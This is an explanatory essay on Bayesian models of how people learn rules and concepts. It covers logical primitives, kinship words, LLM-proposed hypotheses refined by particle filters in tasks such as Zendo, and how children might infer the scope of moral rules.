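A rule's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with "and", "or" and "not", the rule "red or square, but not both" becomes "red and not square, or square and not red", which is much longer than "red or square". In a language with a single word for "one or the other but not both", the two rules are equally long. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Psychologists can measure how hard people find each rule, and if the "not both" rule is much harder, people probably lack a basic operation for it.

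Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this idea on a large scale. They taught 108 rules to 1,596 people online, with about 20 people for each rule and sequence of examples. Participants had to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". For each of 25 sets of one to five shapes, they guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen as they moved on to the next set. Some rules, such as "circle and blue", concerned each object alone, while others, such as "the unique largest", depended on the rest of the set.

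The researchers then gave the same Bayesian learner different sets of logical operations. They fitted each version's parameters to people's answers from one sequence of examples per rule and tested its predictions on the other sequence. The table shows the results for rules that can be written without referring to other objects. A gap of 8 means people's answers were about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable under the best version as under the version compared with it.

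| Operations available to the learner | Gap in log-likelihood from the best |
|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 0 |
| "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | 8 |
| Groups of "or" joined by "and" | 36 |
| Groups of "and" joined by "or", as in Rational Rules | 47 |
| "And", "or", "not" | 130 |
| "And", "or", "not", "implies" | 144 |
| "If these features, then that one" (Horn clauses) | 185 |
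| Only "not both" | 519 |
| Only "neither" | 563 |
| The best set, without a preference for short rules | 2,825 |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 7,338 |

"Not both" can express every rule that the other operations can. For example, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". A learner limited to "not both" can therefore learn the same rules as the others, but different ones are easy for it to learn, and its predictions don't match people's mistakes. The two largest gaps also suggest that people use rules in this task and prefer short ones.

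The experiment doesn't establish which of the richer languages people use. In a statistical comparison, Piantadosi and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the best language from the next four, and repeated runs of the fitting program changed the order of the top four. When they added rules that depend on other objects, the best language included "there is an object such that" and "for every object", but not similar phrases that apply to whole sets or properties.

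The fitted learner was also far from ideal. To match people's answers, it had to treat nearly half the labels as noise and give an example ten places back a tenth of the weight of a recent one. It explained 88% of the variation in people's answers on the sequences it had not been fitted to. Lake and colleagues have since predicted the answers more accurately with a neural network trained on people's responses.

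People gave the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 56% by chance, but they could answer correctly without having found the right rule. A person who thinks "wudsy" means "one of the largest" will usually be right when it means "the unique largest", since the two differ only when there is a tie. When asked for definitions, participants learning either rule wrote "tallest". The simulated learner made similar mistakes. For the rule "exactly one other object is the same colour", it settled on the simpler "another object is the same colour" and had not switched to the right rule by the end of the experiment. A preference for short rules makes such errors likely when a shorter rule gives nearly the same answers as the intended one.

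### Learning the words for relatives

Children often have to learn words without anyone telling them what the words don't apply to. In *Logical word learning*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2021) modelled how children might learn words such as "grandpa", using a grammar for the prior and the size principle for the likelihood. The grammar combines functions that move around a family tree, such as "parent of" and "child of", with functions that select people by properties such as sex and generation. For example, "grandpa" is male(parent(parent(X))), where X is the speaker. A rule can also name a particular person.

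The prior is the product of the probabilities of the grammar's choices. The weights that Mollica and Piantadosi give imply a probability of 1/26 for each function, 10/26 for the speaker, and 1/962 for each of the 37 people in the simulated family. "Grandfather" needs one more function than "grandparent", so its prior is 26 times lower. If half of all grandparents are men, each example of a grandfather being called "grandpa" is about twice as likely if the word means "grandfather" as if it means "grandparent". Four examples favour "grandfather" by 16 to 1, which is not enough to overcome the prior, but five favour it by 32 to 1, which is.

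The likelihood also allows for mistakes, so one misused word cannot rule out the correct meaning. The likelihood resembles Navarro and colleagues' mixture of strong and weak sampling, but here the learner assumes that 90% of examples are drawn from the word's meaning and that the rest pair a speaker and a relative at random.

The model may explain why young children sometimes use a word too narrowly, such as applying "blanky" only to their own blanket. Before any examples, a meaning that names one particular person is about 47 times as probable as "grandfather". Once the child hears the word used for a second man, a meaning that lists both men has a prior about 500 times lower than "grandfather", which favors the general meaning. At other stages, the learner prefers simple rules that are too broad and uses the word for too many people.

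In simulations, the model learned the kinship words of English, Turkish, Pukapuka and Yanomamö. Simplicity alone did not reproduce the order in which children learn English kinship words. Mollica and Piantadosi concluded that the order probably also depends on how much contact children have with different relatives. Because there were no detailed records of what children hear and say about their families over the years, they simulated the examples and compared the results only with general trends in earlier studies.

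### Does the learner already have every concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an objection that applies to all these models. To test whether "wudsy" means "blue circle", a learner must be able to represent that hypothesis, so it must already have the concept of a blue circle. If learning consists only of testing hypotheses, a learner must already have every concept it can learn, and can use experience only to find out which one a word stands for. A grammar seems to make the problem worse, because it assigns a prior to an unlimited number of rules before the learner has seen anything.

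The usual reply is that learners build new concepts from old parts. In *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg describe concepts as elements that people combine and recombine. On this view, someone who has "blue", "circle" and "and" can form "blue circle" even if they never have before, much as an English speaker can understand a sentence that nobody has said before. The psychologist Amy Perfors distinguished the latent hypothesis space, which contains everything a learner could construct, from the explicit hypothesis space, which contains what the learner has constructed so far and grows through learning.

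Learning one concept can also make others easier to learn. In an example from Goodman and colleagues' 2008 paper, someone learns that a "dax" is a red square and then meets "blickets", which are fuzzy red squares. If "dax" has become a basic feature, the rule for blickets needs only two features, "fuzzy" and "dax", instead of three. In the small grammar above, one fewer feature raises the prior by a factor of about 32. The learner could already express the rule before learning "dax", but now needs much less evidence to accept it.

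In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) states the limits of this reply more exactly. Bayesian updating changes the probabilities of a fixed set of events, but it cannot add events to the set or give them meaning. Wu mainly discusses David Hume's question of how people acquire the idea that a cause makes its effect necessary, but the point applies to any concept.

Whether the model learns new concepts depends on what it means to have one. If a learner already has every concept that its language can express, constructing "blue circle" adds nothing new, and Fodor's objection stands. Wu accepts that if having a concept means being able to use it, such models explain how a learner acquires one, because the search for rules changes which concepts the learner can use. In 2025, Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi went further and treated having a concept as a matter of degree, so that a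 learner has a concept more fully as it becomes easier to select and represent.

The second meaning seems more useful for explaining what people can do after seeing some examples, since people can't apply a rule they have never put together. But it only helps with concepts that have parts. Updating doesn't explain where "red", "parent" and "and" come from, and Fodor himself allowed that experience might produce concepts in some way other than testing hypotheses. Mollica and Piantadosi chose their basic functions based on their best guess about children's abilities, and they leave the question of what children actually start with to future experiments.

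## Searching for rules written as sentences and programs

A grammar can generate an unlimited number of rules, and a learner has to find the right one among them. With only 20 operations, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten operations, most of them useless. Modellers have usually kept the language small, which excludes rules that people can easily think of, or searched through far more candidates than a person could. A newer approach is to use a large language model, a program trained to predict text, to generate a few candidates in ordinary English, and then to weigh them with Bayes' rule.

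### Candidates from a language model

Ellis (2023) built an early model of this kind in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. For the number game, he gave the examples to Codex, a language model trained on computer code, and had it complete a sentence beginning "The number is". Each completion, such as "a power of 2", became a hypothesis. Codex then translated each sentence into a short Python program, and running the program on every number from 1 to 100 showed which numbers fit the rule.

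The model weights each distinct hypothesis by its prior times its likelihood, then predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions with those weights. The likelihood combines the size principle with an allowance for errors, as in Mollica and Piantadosi's model of kinship words.

Ellis tried two priors. The first favoured sentences to which a small language model assigned higher probability. For the second, he converted each sentence into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then adjusted the weights on those numbers until the predictions matched people's judgments.

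The first prior fit the ratings from Tenenbaum's eight participants decently, and the second fit them very closely. Both needed only 50 to 100 suggested hypotheses for each set of examples, compared with about 5,000 on Tenenbaum's list. The fit was much worse when Codex wrote its hypotheses in Python instead of English, or when it suggested them without seeing the examples. Because the ratings are averages over eight people, Ellis thinks one person might need only a couple of dozen hypotheses.

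The second prior has nearly 400 adjustable weights, which is probably more than the number of average ratings to be explained. Ellis tested the model only on ratings he had left out of the fitting, but the fitting could still include ratings of similar numbers after the same examples. The unadjusted prior's decent fit is therefore more convincing than the adjusted prior's close fit.

Ellis also modelled the "wudsy" experiment of Piantadosi and colleagues, using rules suggested by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. With 100 suggestions after each set of shapes, Ellis's model explained 81% of the variation in people's answers to new sequences of examples. A symbolic learner that used logical operations chosen for this experiment fitted people's answers slightly less well after about a billion search steps. The adjusted prior was essential in this experiment because the unadjusted one depended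 too much on how a rule was worded.

The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. When the rule was "the largest shape, provided it is blue", both seem to have learned "the largest blue shape".

Writing rules in English helps most when nobody has anticipated the rule. Ellis taught 16 new people either "shapes with the majority colour" or "shapes with the least common colour", and they learned quickly. Using the prior from the earlier data, his model predicted that people would learn the first rule after two sets of shapes and the second after four, but they needed only three for the second. The symbolic learner could not learn either rule because its 28 operations could not express them.

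### Revising a few hypotheses at a time

Ellis's model weighs all the suggestions it has collected, and he acknowledges that it doesn't explain why the order of examples affects people. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) instead models a learner who keeps a small set of hypotheses and revises them as examples arrive.

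Each hypothesis is an English sentence paired with a Python program. The prior favours short sentences, and the likelihood depends on whether the program gives the right answers. After each new example e, the old posterior serves as the prior for the next step:

P(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ P(e_T | h) P(h | e₁, …, e_T₋₁)

An exact learner would have to do this for every possible sentence. A particle filter does it for a few hypotheses, called particles, and replaces the poor ones as it goes. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld, Le and Ellis introduced the version used here in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024).

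An example from the game of Zendo shows one update. Players build scenes out of coloured blocks and learn whether each scene obeys a hidden rule. Suppose a player knows that a scene with a red block touching a blue block obeys the rule, and has four particles, two copies of "there is a blue block" and two of "there is a red block". The player then builds a scene with a blue block touching a green one and learns that it breaks the rule.

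First, the learner runs the programs on the new scene. "There is a blue block" wrongly accepts it, while "there is a red block" correctly rejects it.

Second, the language model receives the failed sentence and the new result, and suggests small changes to it. After a result like this in one of the 2024 runs, the model changed "there must be a blue block" to "there must be a blue block touching a red block".

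Third, the learner weighs the old and new candidates by prior times likelihood, counting every scene so far. In Zendo, the prior is inversely proportional to the square of the number of words in the rule. "There is a red block" has five words, so its prior is proportional to 1/25. "There is a blue block touching a red block" has nine, which gives 1/81. Both rules fit both scenes, so the shorter one gets a weight of 0.76 and the longer one 0.24. The old rule about blue blocks gets a weight of zero.

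Finally, in a step called resampling, the learner draws four new particles at random in proportion to these weights. On average, this produces three copies of the shorter rule and one of the longer, and the learner is then ready for another scene.

This learner uses hard rules, which allow no exceptions. The model can also use fuzzy rules, which are usually right. If a rule is right 70% of the time when it accepts a scene and 90% of the time when it rejects one, "there is a blue block" still has a weight of about 0.20 and may be drawn.

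### Rules that change lists

In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) created a harder test with 250 rules that each turn one list of numbers into another. On each trial, people saw an input such as [1, 3, 9, 7], typed the output they expected, and then saw the correct answer, in this case [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly everyone worked out this rule, "repeat every element", within three examples. About half of the participants never worked out another rule, which outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

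The researchers analysed answers from 389 people on 100 of the rules, with 11 trials for each rule. People typed exactly the right list 52% of the time on average, and averages for individual rules ranged from 4% to 87%. Guessing would almost never produce the right list. Most of those who reported their level of programming experience said they had none.

Rule and colleagues built a symbolic model whose language includes operations for revising programs, such as merging several similar rules into a general one. It matched typical human performance with 500,000 search steps per trial. People can't plausibly search that much. They usually answered in about 15 seconds, and if considering one hypothesis takes half a second to a second, even a slow 30-second answer allows only 30 to 60 hypotheses.

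Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave their model only five proposals from GPT-4 at each step, but it predicted which of the 250 rules people would find hard far better than the symbolic model did with 500,000 steps. On the 100 easier rules, they also compared how accuracy changed from trial to trial, and their model came closest to people on 70. The other 30 were split about evenly between the symbolic model and a version of their model that processed all the examples at once.

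The comparison over all 250 rules is a little unfair to the symbolic model. Rule and colleagues had tested it only on the first 100 because its small language suited those better. The model also learned at a rate within the human range with only 20 steps per trial, so it didn't need 500,000 steps to resemble people.

The rules are available online, so they might also have been in GPT-4's training data. Rule and colleagues checked for this with Codex by giving it new examples of the same rules, and it did about as well as on the original examples. This makes it less likely that Codex relied on memorized examples, but they did not test GPT-4.

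### When the order of examples matters

In 2017, Pratiksha Thaker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman studied the effect of order in the number game, which the exact Bayesian model can't explain. They showed people the same seven numbers in two orders:

- 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

All of the numbers except 31 are multiples of three. People who saw 31 early settled on a rule like "numbers around 30" and kept it even when later numbers suggested multiples of three. Those who saw it late settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception.

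A simplified calculation shows how a particle filter can produce this effect. Suppose a learner starts with two equally probable rules, "multiples of three" and "numbers from 25 to 35". It assumes that one example in 100 is wrong and ignores the size of the rules, so each example outside a rule divides that rule's weight by 99. By the end, one example has fallen outside "multiples of three" and four have fallen outside "25 to 35". An exact learner therefore favours "multiples of three" by 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1, in either order of the examples.

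If 31 comes second, however, "multiples of three" has only a hundredth of the total weight after three numbers. A learner that then draws 70 particles will keep at least one copy of the rule about half the time, and one that draws 20 will do so 18% of the time. Once no copies remain, later multiples of three can't raise the rule's weight unless something proposes the rule again. The learner may instead widen "25 to 35" to "20 to 40". If 31 comes sixth, "multiples of three" already has so much more weight than the other rules that one exception hardly affects it.

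Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced both human results with their full model. Some of Thaker's participants had to remember three other numbers during the task, which made them stick more firmly to their first idea. Reducing the number of particles from 70 to 20 had the same effect on the model.

Particle filters don't always favour early evidence, though. Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects*, simulated people judging whether a plant causes or prevents an allergic reaction. One half of the evidence suggested that it causes the reaction, and the other half that it prevents it. The first half had more influence in an experiment where people gave their judgment after seeing all the evidence, while the second half had more influence in an experiment where they gave a judgment after every ten cases.

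A particle filter that resampled after every case favoured the first half, because particles inconsistent with it soon disappeared. When the filter also varied the particles after resampling, it favoured the most recent half. Without resampling, the order of the cases had no effect. Abbott and Griffiths plausibly suggest that giving a judgment makes people reconsider their hypotheses. However, because the model can produce either order effect, observing one of them is only weak evidence for it. The effect of distraction is better evidence, because it links a change in the learner to a particular change in the model.

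### Scores in Zendo

In 2018, Neil Bramley and colleagues collected data from 30 people playing Zendo. Each game began with one scene that obeyed the rule, and players then built and tested seven more. At the end, they judged whether each of eight new scenes obeyed the rule, as half of them did. The ten rules included "nothing is upright" and "a blue and a red touch". *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* compares these people with several models, which received the scenes as written descriptions. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in people's accuracy each model explained, across rules and across scenes that did or didn't obey them.

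| Player | Correct out of 8 | Variation in human accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| Language model alone | 4.60 | 25% |
| Particle filter with hard rules | 6.55 | 10% |
| Particle filter with fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 57% |

The hidden rules had no exceptions, which gives an advantage to a learner who looks for such rules. People seem to have allowed for exceptions, perhaps because most regularities in daily life have some. The model that best predicts people's judgments therefore differs from the one that best recovers the rule. Someone building a machine to work out what a user means would have to choose between these two aims.

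The fuzzy model also predicted people's individual answers better than the model Bramley and colleagues had designed for the game, even though theirs had parameters fitted to those answers. But the fuzzy model was also tuned. Its designers told the language model not to propose rules such as "there is no green block", partly because this made the results more human-like. They also found that people's accuracy was easier to match when the model's error rate was higher for scenes a rule accepts than for scenes it rejects.

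### Choosing the most informative question

A Zendo player also has to decide which scene to build. In the model, the language model suggests several scenes and the learner picks the one with the highest expected information gain. This measures how much the learner expects its beliefs to change once it knows the result. For a test or question x with possible results e, it is

Gain(x) = Σ P(e | x) × D(P(h | x, e) ‖ P(h)), summed over the results e

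Here P(h) is the learner's current belief in each hypothesis and P(h | x, e) is its belief after the result. D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the change from one to the other:

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(h) × log₂(new(h)/old(h)), summed over the hypotheses h

Suppose a shop assistant knows that a customer wants one of four equally probable shampoos, two of which are for dry hair. If the assistant asks "Is it for dry hair?", either answer leaves two shampoos and doubles the probability of each, so the information gain is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

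If the assistant instead asks about one shampoo, a yes has a 1/4 chance, raises that shampoo's probability from 1/4 to 1, and gives 2 bits. A no has a 3/4 chance, raises the probability of each of the others from 1/4 to 1/3, and gives about 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits, so the question about dry hair is better. Asking "Do you want a good shampoo?" gives no information if the customer would say yes in every case.

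The same calculation works for blocks. After the update described earlier, three particles hold the rule "there is a red block" and one holds the rule "there is a blue block touching a red block". Testing a red block by itself would give about 0.81 bits of information, because only the first rule accepts it. Testing a red block that touches a blue one would give none, because both rules accept it.

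In Zendo, the particle filter with hard rules scored 6.55 when it chose scenes by expected information gain, 5.84 when it tested random scenes, and 4.72 when the language model chose the scenes. With ten candidates to choose from, the learner scored 6.55 whether they came from the language model or a random generator, so most of the benefit came from using expected information gain to choose among them.

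Piriyakulkij and colleagues applied the method to online shopping. Their assistant asks questions in English to find the product a customer wants from a fixed list. A Python program usually can't determine whether a customer's answer fits a given shampoo, so a language model directly estimates how likely the answer would be if the customer wanted that shampoo. The assistant's questions gained more information than those of a language model prompted to ask questions, even one that reasoned before each question, and the assistant was more likely to find the customer's preferred product. This proof of concept assumes that the right product is on the list and that the language model can estimate how a customer who wanted each product would answer.

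### Is it the small search or the language model?

Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that people make some of their mistakes because they consider only a few hypotheses at a time. But the resemblance to people could also come from the language model. Its training text includes much human writing about numbers, lists and blocks, so its suggestions may already reflect which rules people find natural. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* describes this as an advantage, because it may make a model more human-like without further human data. This explanation would still leave open why people prefer those rules.

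The best evidence for limited search comes from varying the amount of search while keeping the language model the same. Cutting the number of particles reproduced the effect of distraction. In Zendo, the model resembled people most with a moderate number of suggestions. The language model's knowledge can't explain these differences because it didn't change. Thaker and colleagues had also reproduced the order effects with their own particle filter years before GPT-4 existed.

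The model is much less convincing as an account of how people think of rules in the first place. Comparing five proposals with 500,000 search steps leaves out the computation used to train GPT-4. Ellis says his model doesn't explain how people's proposals arise or how they learned to produce them.

The language model may partly substitute for the size principle. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' number task, the likelihood depends only on whether a program accepts each example, not on how many other numbers it accepts, so the rule "any number up to 100" would fit any set of positive examples. Their model presumably avoids such rules because GPT-4 seldom suggests them.

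Still, language models trained on human text were not enough by themselves. GPT-4's answers in the number game clearly differed from people's, and in the "wudsy" task it was less accurate than both people and Ellis's model. On the list rules, language models used alone did not solve the problems well or match people's results. In Zendo, the language model scored 4.60, while guessing would score 4. In a related task, learners had to work out which objects set off a machine. The particle filter with hard rules predicted every combination of objects correctly in 35% of games, and the language model alone never did.

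These results come from models of GPT-4's generation. Piriyakulkij and colleagues left out newer models trained to reason, because that training rewards a single best answer and their method needs many plausible ones. So their experiments don't show how well a current reasoning model would do without the particle filter.

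## Learning how far a moral rule reaches

The rules in Zendo and the list task concerned blocks and numbers, but children have to solve a similar problem with rules about conduct. A child who hears "don't litter" could take it to forbid only dropping litter, or to mean that there should be as little litter as possible, in which case walking past somebody else's wrapper is wrong too. Researchers call a rule act-based if it forbids only producing an outcome, and consequence-based if it also forbids allowing the outcome. Most people read "don't litter" as act-based, although few parents explain the difference.

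Adults draw even finer distinctions. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think that a bystander may divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person, but may not stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. These answers fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is the means to a good end than when it is a side effect. Moral nativists, who compare morality to grammar as Noam Chomsky describes it, argue that children hear too little to learn such distinctions and must have an innate faculty for them. Others think that emotions produce the distinctions. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed instead that children could learn them with the size principle.

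### A narrow rule inside a wide one

Someone who drops a wrapper breaks both versions of the littering rule, while someone who walks past one on the ground breaks only the consequence-based version. Violations of the act-based rule are therefore a subset of violations of the consequence-based rule, just as dalmatians are a subset of dogs. If every example of wrongdoing a child encounters falls in the subset, the size principle favours the act-based rule.

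Suppose that for every person who drops a wrapper, nine walk past one. A violation picked at random will then be a dropped wrapper one time in ten under the consequence-based rule, and every time under the act-based rule. Each example of somebody being told off for dropping litter therefore favours the act-based rule by 10 to 1, and four examples favour it by 10,000 to 1.

The same argument applies to intentions. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives the example of a child who makes a classmate cry. The child might make the classmate cry on purpose to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. Intended harm is a subset of foreseen harm, so a learner who sees adults condemn only intended harm should infer a rule against intending harm.

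The examples that children hear do seem to be the narrow kind. According to May, a collection of recorded conversations suggests that adults often tell children only what they themselves should or shouldn't do. In another analysis of conversations between parents and children, Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch found little explicit moral instruction, mostly in the form of "no!" or "don't!". Lopez adds that adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share.

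### What parents choose to comment on

These recordings show what children hear but not why. The argument assumes strong sampling, and Lopez, replying to a reader's comment, says that learners expect examples to be "random and representative". But parents react to what their own children do. They might comment on a wrapper their child dropped and ignore one the child walked past, whichever rule they believed in.

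Suppose a parent does believe in the consequence-based rule, and sees a child drop 10 wrappers and walk past 90. The parent comments on every dropped wrapper, but on only one of the 90. Ten of the parent's 11 comments are about dropping litter, compared with all of them under the act-based rule. Each comment about dropping litter therefore favours the act-based rule by only 1.1 to 1. Four such comments favour it by about 1.5 to 1, and the child would need 25 to reach 10 to 1. If the parent never commented on walking past litter, the child could not tell the two rules apart from any number of comments.

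One possible reply is that a parent who wanted a child to pick up other people's litter would have to say so, because the child would be unlikely to guess it. A child who expects parents to teach helpfully can therefore take their silence as evidence that the rule doesn't require this, as in pedagogical sampling. But this requires children to treat a scolding as a lesson about the whole rule, when it may only have been a reaction to a mess. Researchers could test this by showing participants identical violations and telling half of them that the person who reported the violations had been asked to look only at what people did.

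In the 2016 study, participants inferred that a rule was act-based from a single example in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome. The size principle could explain this if the size ratio were 10 to 1, because one example would then give the act-based rule a probability of 0.91. At 1.1 to 1, the probability would be only 0.52. People can't tell from a single example which ratio to use, so they probably already had some preference for act-based rules.

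### Bags of marbles

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, accept that people have this bias but suggest that they learned it. They use an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Somebody draws marbles from several bags and finds that some bags contain only black marbles and others only white ones. When the first marble from a new bag is blue, they expect the rest of that bag to be blue, although they have never seen a blue marble before. They have learned an overhypothesis, which is a belief about what kind of rule is usual, in this case that each bag contains marbles of a single colour.

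Suppose, for example, that a learner considers two overhypotheses equally likely. Under the first, each bag is all black or all white, with equal probability. Under the second, every bag is an even mixture of black and white. The learner draws four marbles from a bag and all are black. The chance of this is 1/2 under the first overhypothesis and 1/16 under the second, so the draw favours the first by 8 to 1. Three bags that each give four matching marbles favour it by 512 to 1, even if the colour differs between bags. Before this evidence, a learner who drew one marble from a bag would have expected the next to match it with probability 0.75. After the three bags, a learner who draws one marble from a fourth bag expects the next to match it with probability 0.999.

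For moral rules, the idea is that most rules a child learns are act-based, so the child comes to expect the next one to be act-based too. One example is then enough. Ayars and Nichols tested whether people's expectations about a new rule depend on the rules they have just learned:

- In the first study, people learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome.
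- In the second, people who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another than people who had learned only one.
- In the third, people read either laws against deliberate acts or strict-liability laws, which hold people responsible even for accidents. Those who had read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that experience can change the bias. They are weaker evidence about its origin, because experience could also change an innate bias. The effect of so few examples is also a little surprising. Suppose an adult has learned 98 rules, all act-based, and began by treating every possible proportion of act-based rules as equally likely. They should give the next rule a 1% chance of being consequence-based, and only about 4% after learning three consequence-based rules in a laboratory. If the shift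 was larger than that, participants presumably treated the experiment as a separate domain with its own customs.

It also isn't obvious that act-based rules are so common in daily life. May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A child who grows up with chores will hear plenty of complaints about things left undone. The overhypothesis may need separate expectations for prohibitions and duties.

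People also form expectations about conduct that no rule mentions. Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found that people who learned only prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed, while people who learned only permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden. In one such experiment, adults who learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn concluded that mice may not enter the green one. Nichols explains such results by pedagogical sampling, according to Paladino's (2023) review of one of his books. Learners assume that the teacher chose the examples to be helpful, and a helpful teacher would have no reason to list two barns if mice could go anywhere.

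### Whom a rule binds

Rules also differ in whom they cover. The rule against taking money from the till exempts cashiers, but the rule against stealing it applies to everyone. Psychologists have often attributed rules that cover only one group to a tribal bias, in which people automatically treat whatever a group does as a rule for that group. In experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard that imaginary creatures called Hibbles eat one kind of berry and others called Glerks eat another. Most said that it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the kind that Hibbles eat.

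In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people instead infer a rule's scope from the evidence. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three of the four conditions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one as breaking a rule. That group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the island's inhabitants in the three mixed conditions, and all of them in the fourth.

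If the rule covers everyone, four random violators are unlikely to all come from a small minority. The size principle therefore favours a group-bound rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1, when the violators' group is 20% of the population, but by only 1.25⁴, or 2.4 to 1, when it is 80%. A learner with an automatic group bias should answer the same way in both cases, because the two groups wear ribbons equally often.

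The table shows how often people applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group, compared with a Bayesian learner that starts with both rules equally likely. The researchers tested 120 children aged five to eight in two of the conditions.

| Share of islanders in the violators' group | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | |
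| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | |

Adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, and so did those of the seven- and eight-year-olds. These older children applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, in 24% of usable trials with the small group and 55% with the large one. The younger children did so about 60% of the time in both conditions. However, the researchers excluded 22% of the children's trials because the child had not applied the rule even to the group in the video, so some children may not have understood the task.

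Group labels alone therefore don't determine what people infer, though they may still have some influence. Partington and colleagues also conclude that people have a prior bias towards inclusive rules, because everyone applied the rule to the other group more often than the unbiased learner did. In an earlier report on the adults, *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) compared the adults' answers with those of learners whose priors made inclusive rules 2 to 200 times as probable as group-bound ones.

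No single prior fits the adults' answers. A learner would have to start out thinking inclusive rules about 240 times as probable to match the 28% in the first row, about 10 times to match the second row, and about 2 times to match the third. A learner with no bias fits these three rows much better if it gives the four violations together only 0.6 times the weight of a single random draw. It would then apply the rule to the other group 28%, 40% and 47% of the time. Much of the apparent bias could therefore come from people making little use of the size principle, as they did in Navarro and colleagues' experiments. Averaging the answers of people with very different priors could also produce this pattern.

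The last row is better evidence of a bias. When only one group lived on the island, both rules covered the same islanders, so size gave no reason to prefer either. Yet 71% of adults applied the rule to someone from another group, which suggests a preference of about 2.4 to 1 for inclusive rules.

If that is right, people tend to infer narrow rules about what is forbidden but wide rules about who must obey. The size principle favours the narrow rule in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may have learned an overhypothesis that norms usually apply to everyone.

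A learner might also wonder whether a moral claim holds everywhere or only relative to a place or group. May gives the example of a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then notices that people in films call it a summer month. The child can conclude that each claim is true in its own hemisphere. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat agreement about a moral claim as evidence that it is universally true. This inference is reasonable up to a point, but people can also agree because they all learned the same mistake.

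### Nichols's book and its critics

Nichols (2021) combined these studies into a general theory in *Rational rules*. He argues that people acquire important parts of morality through general-purpose statistical learning, and that the resulting beliefs are rational in the sense that they follow from the evidence. He argues separately that act-based rules are also useful. According to Paladino, Nichols thinks people are more likely to keep a rule that is simple, asks little of them and suits their emotions.

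May is sympathetic to the theory but thinks it covers only part of moral learning. The evidence in Nichols's account is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may not be a good guide to what is wrong. A child who reasons perfectly from the scoldings of an unjust community will therefore learn that community's rules accurately, even if those rules are wrong.

May also doubts that statistical learning explains moral change, although Nichols suggests that different evidence could lead people to more inclusive moralities. When Americans became more accepting of gay people, attitudes changed across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so most of the change can't have come from children learning new rules from their parents. May thinks a larger factor was that people discovered that someone they loved was gay. They then had to reconcile their respect for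 that person with their general disapproval, and many gave up the disapproval. Adults do still learn from feedback. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly' (2025)* found in two experiments that people learned new moral rules from corrections, and that their preferences shifted towards the new rules when these led to utilitarian choices. In May's example, though, a parent notices the inconsistency without being corrected.

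The legal scholar John Mikhail, a leading nativist, objects that children learn much more complicated rules than those in the experiments. Lopez explains that, in Mikhail's view, the doctrine of double effect requires a learner to track ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. Partington and colleagues note that Mikhail also points to the duty to rescue and the prohibition on unreasonable risks. Rules against violence have further exceptions for self-defence, duress and honest mistakes. Participants in Nichols's experiments mostly had to choose between two simple readings, using concepts such as "intention" and "cause" that they already had.

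Nichols can reply that the nativist argument depends on the evidence being too poor for learning, and that his experiments show how much people can infer from a few examples. He also argues that earlier critics of nativism had offered no systematic alternative. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that learning such distinctions is impossible, but nativists usually say that it is improbable. To answer them, he would need to show that children hear enough examples of the complicated rules.

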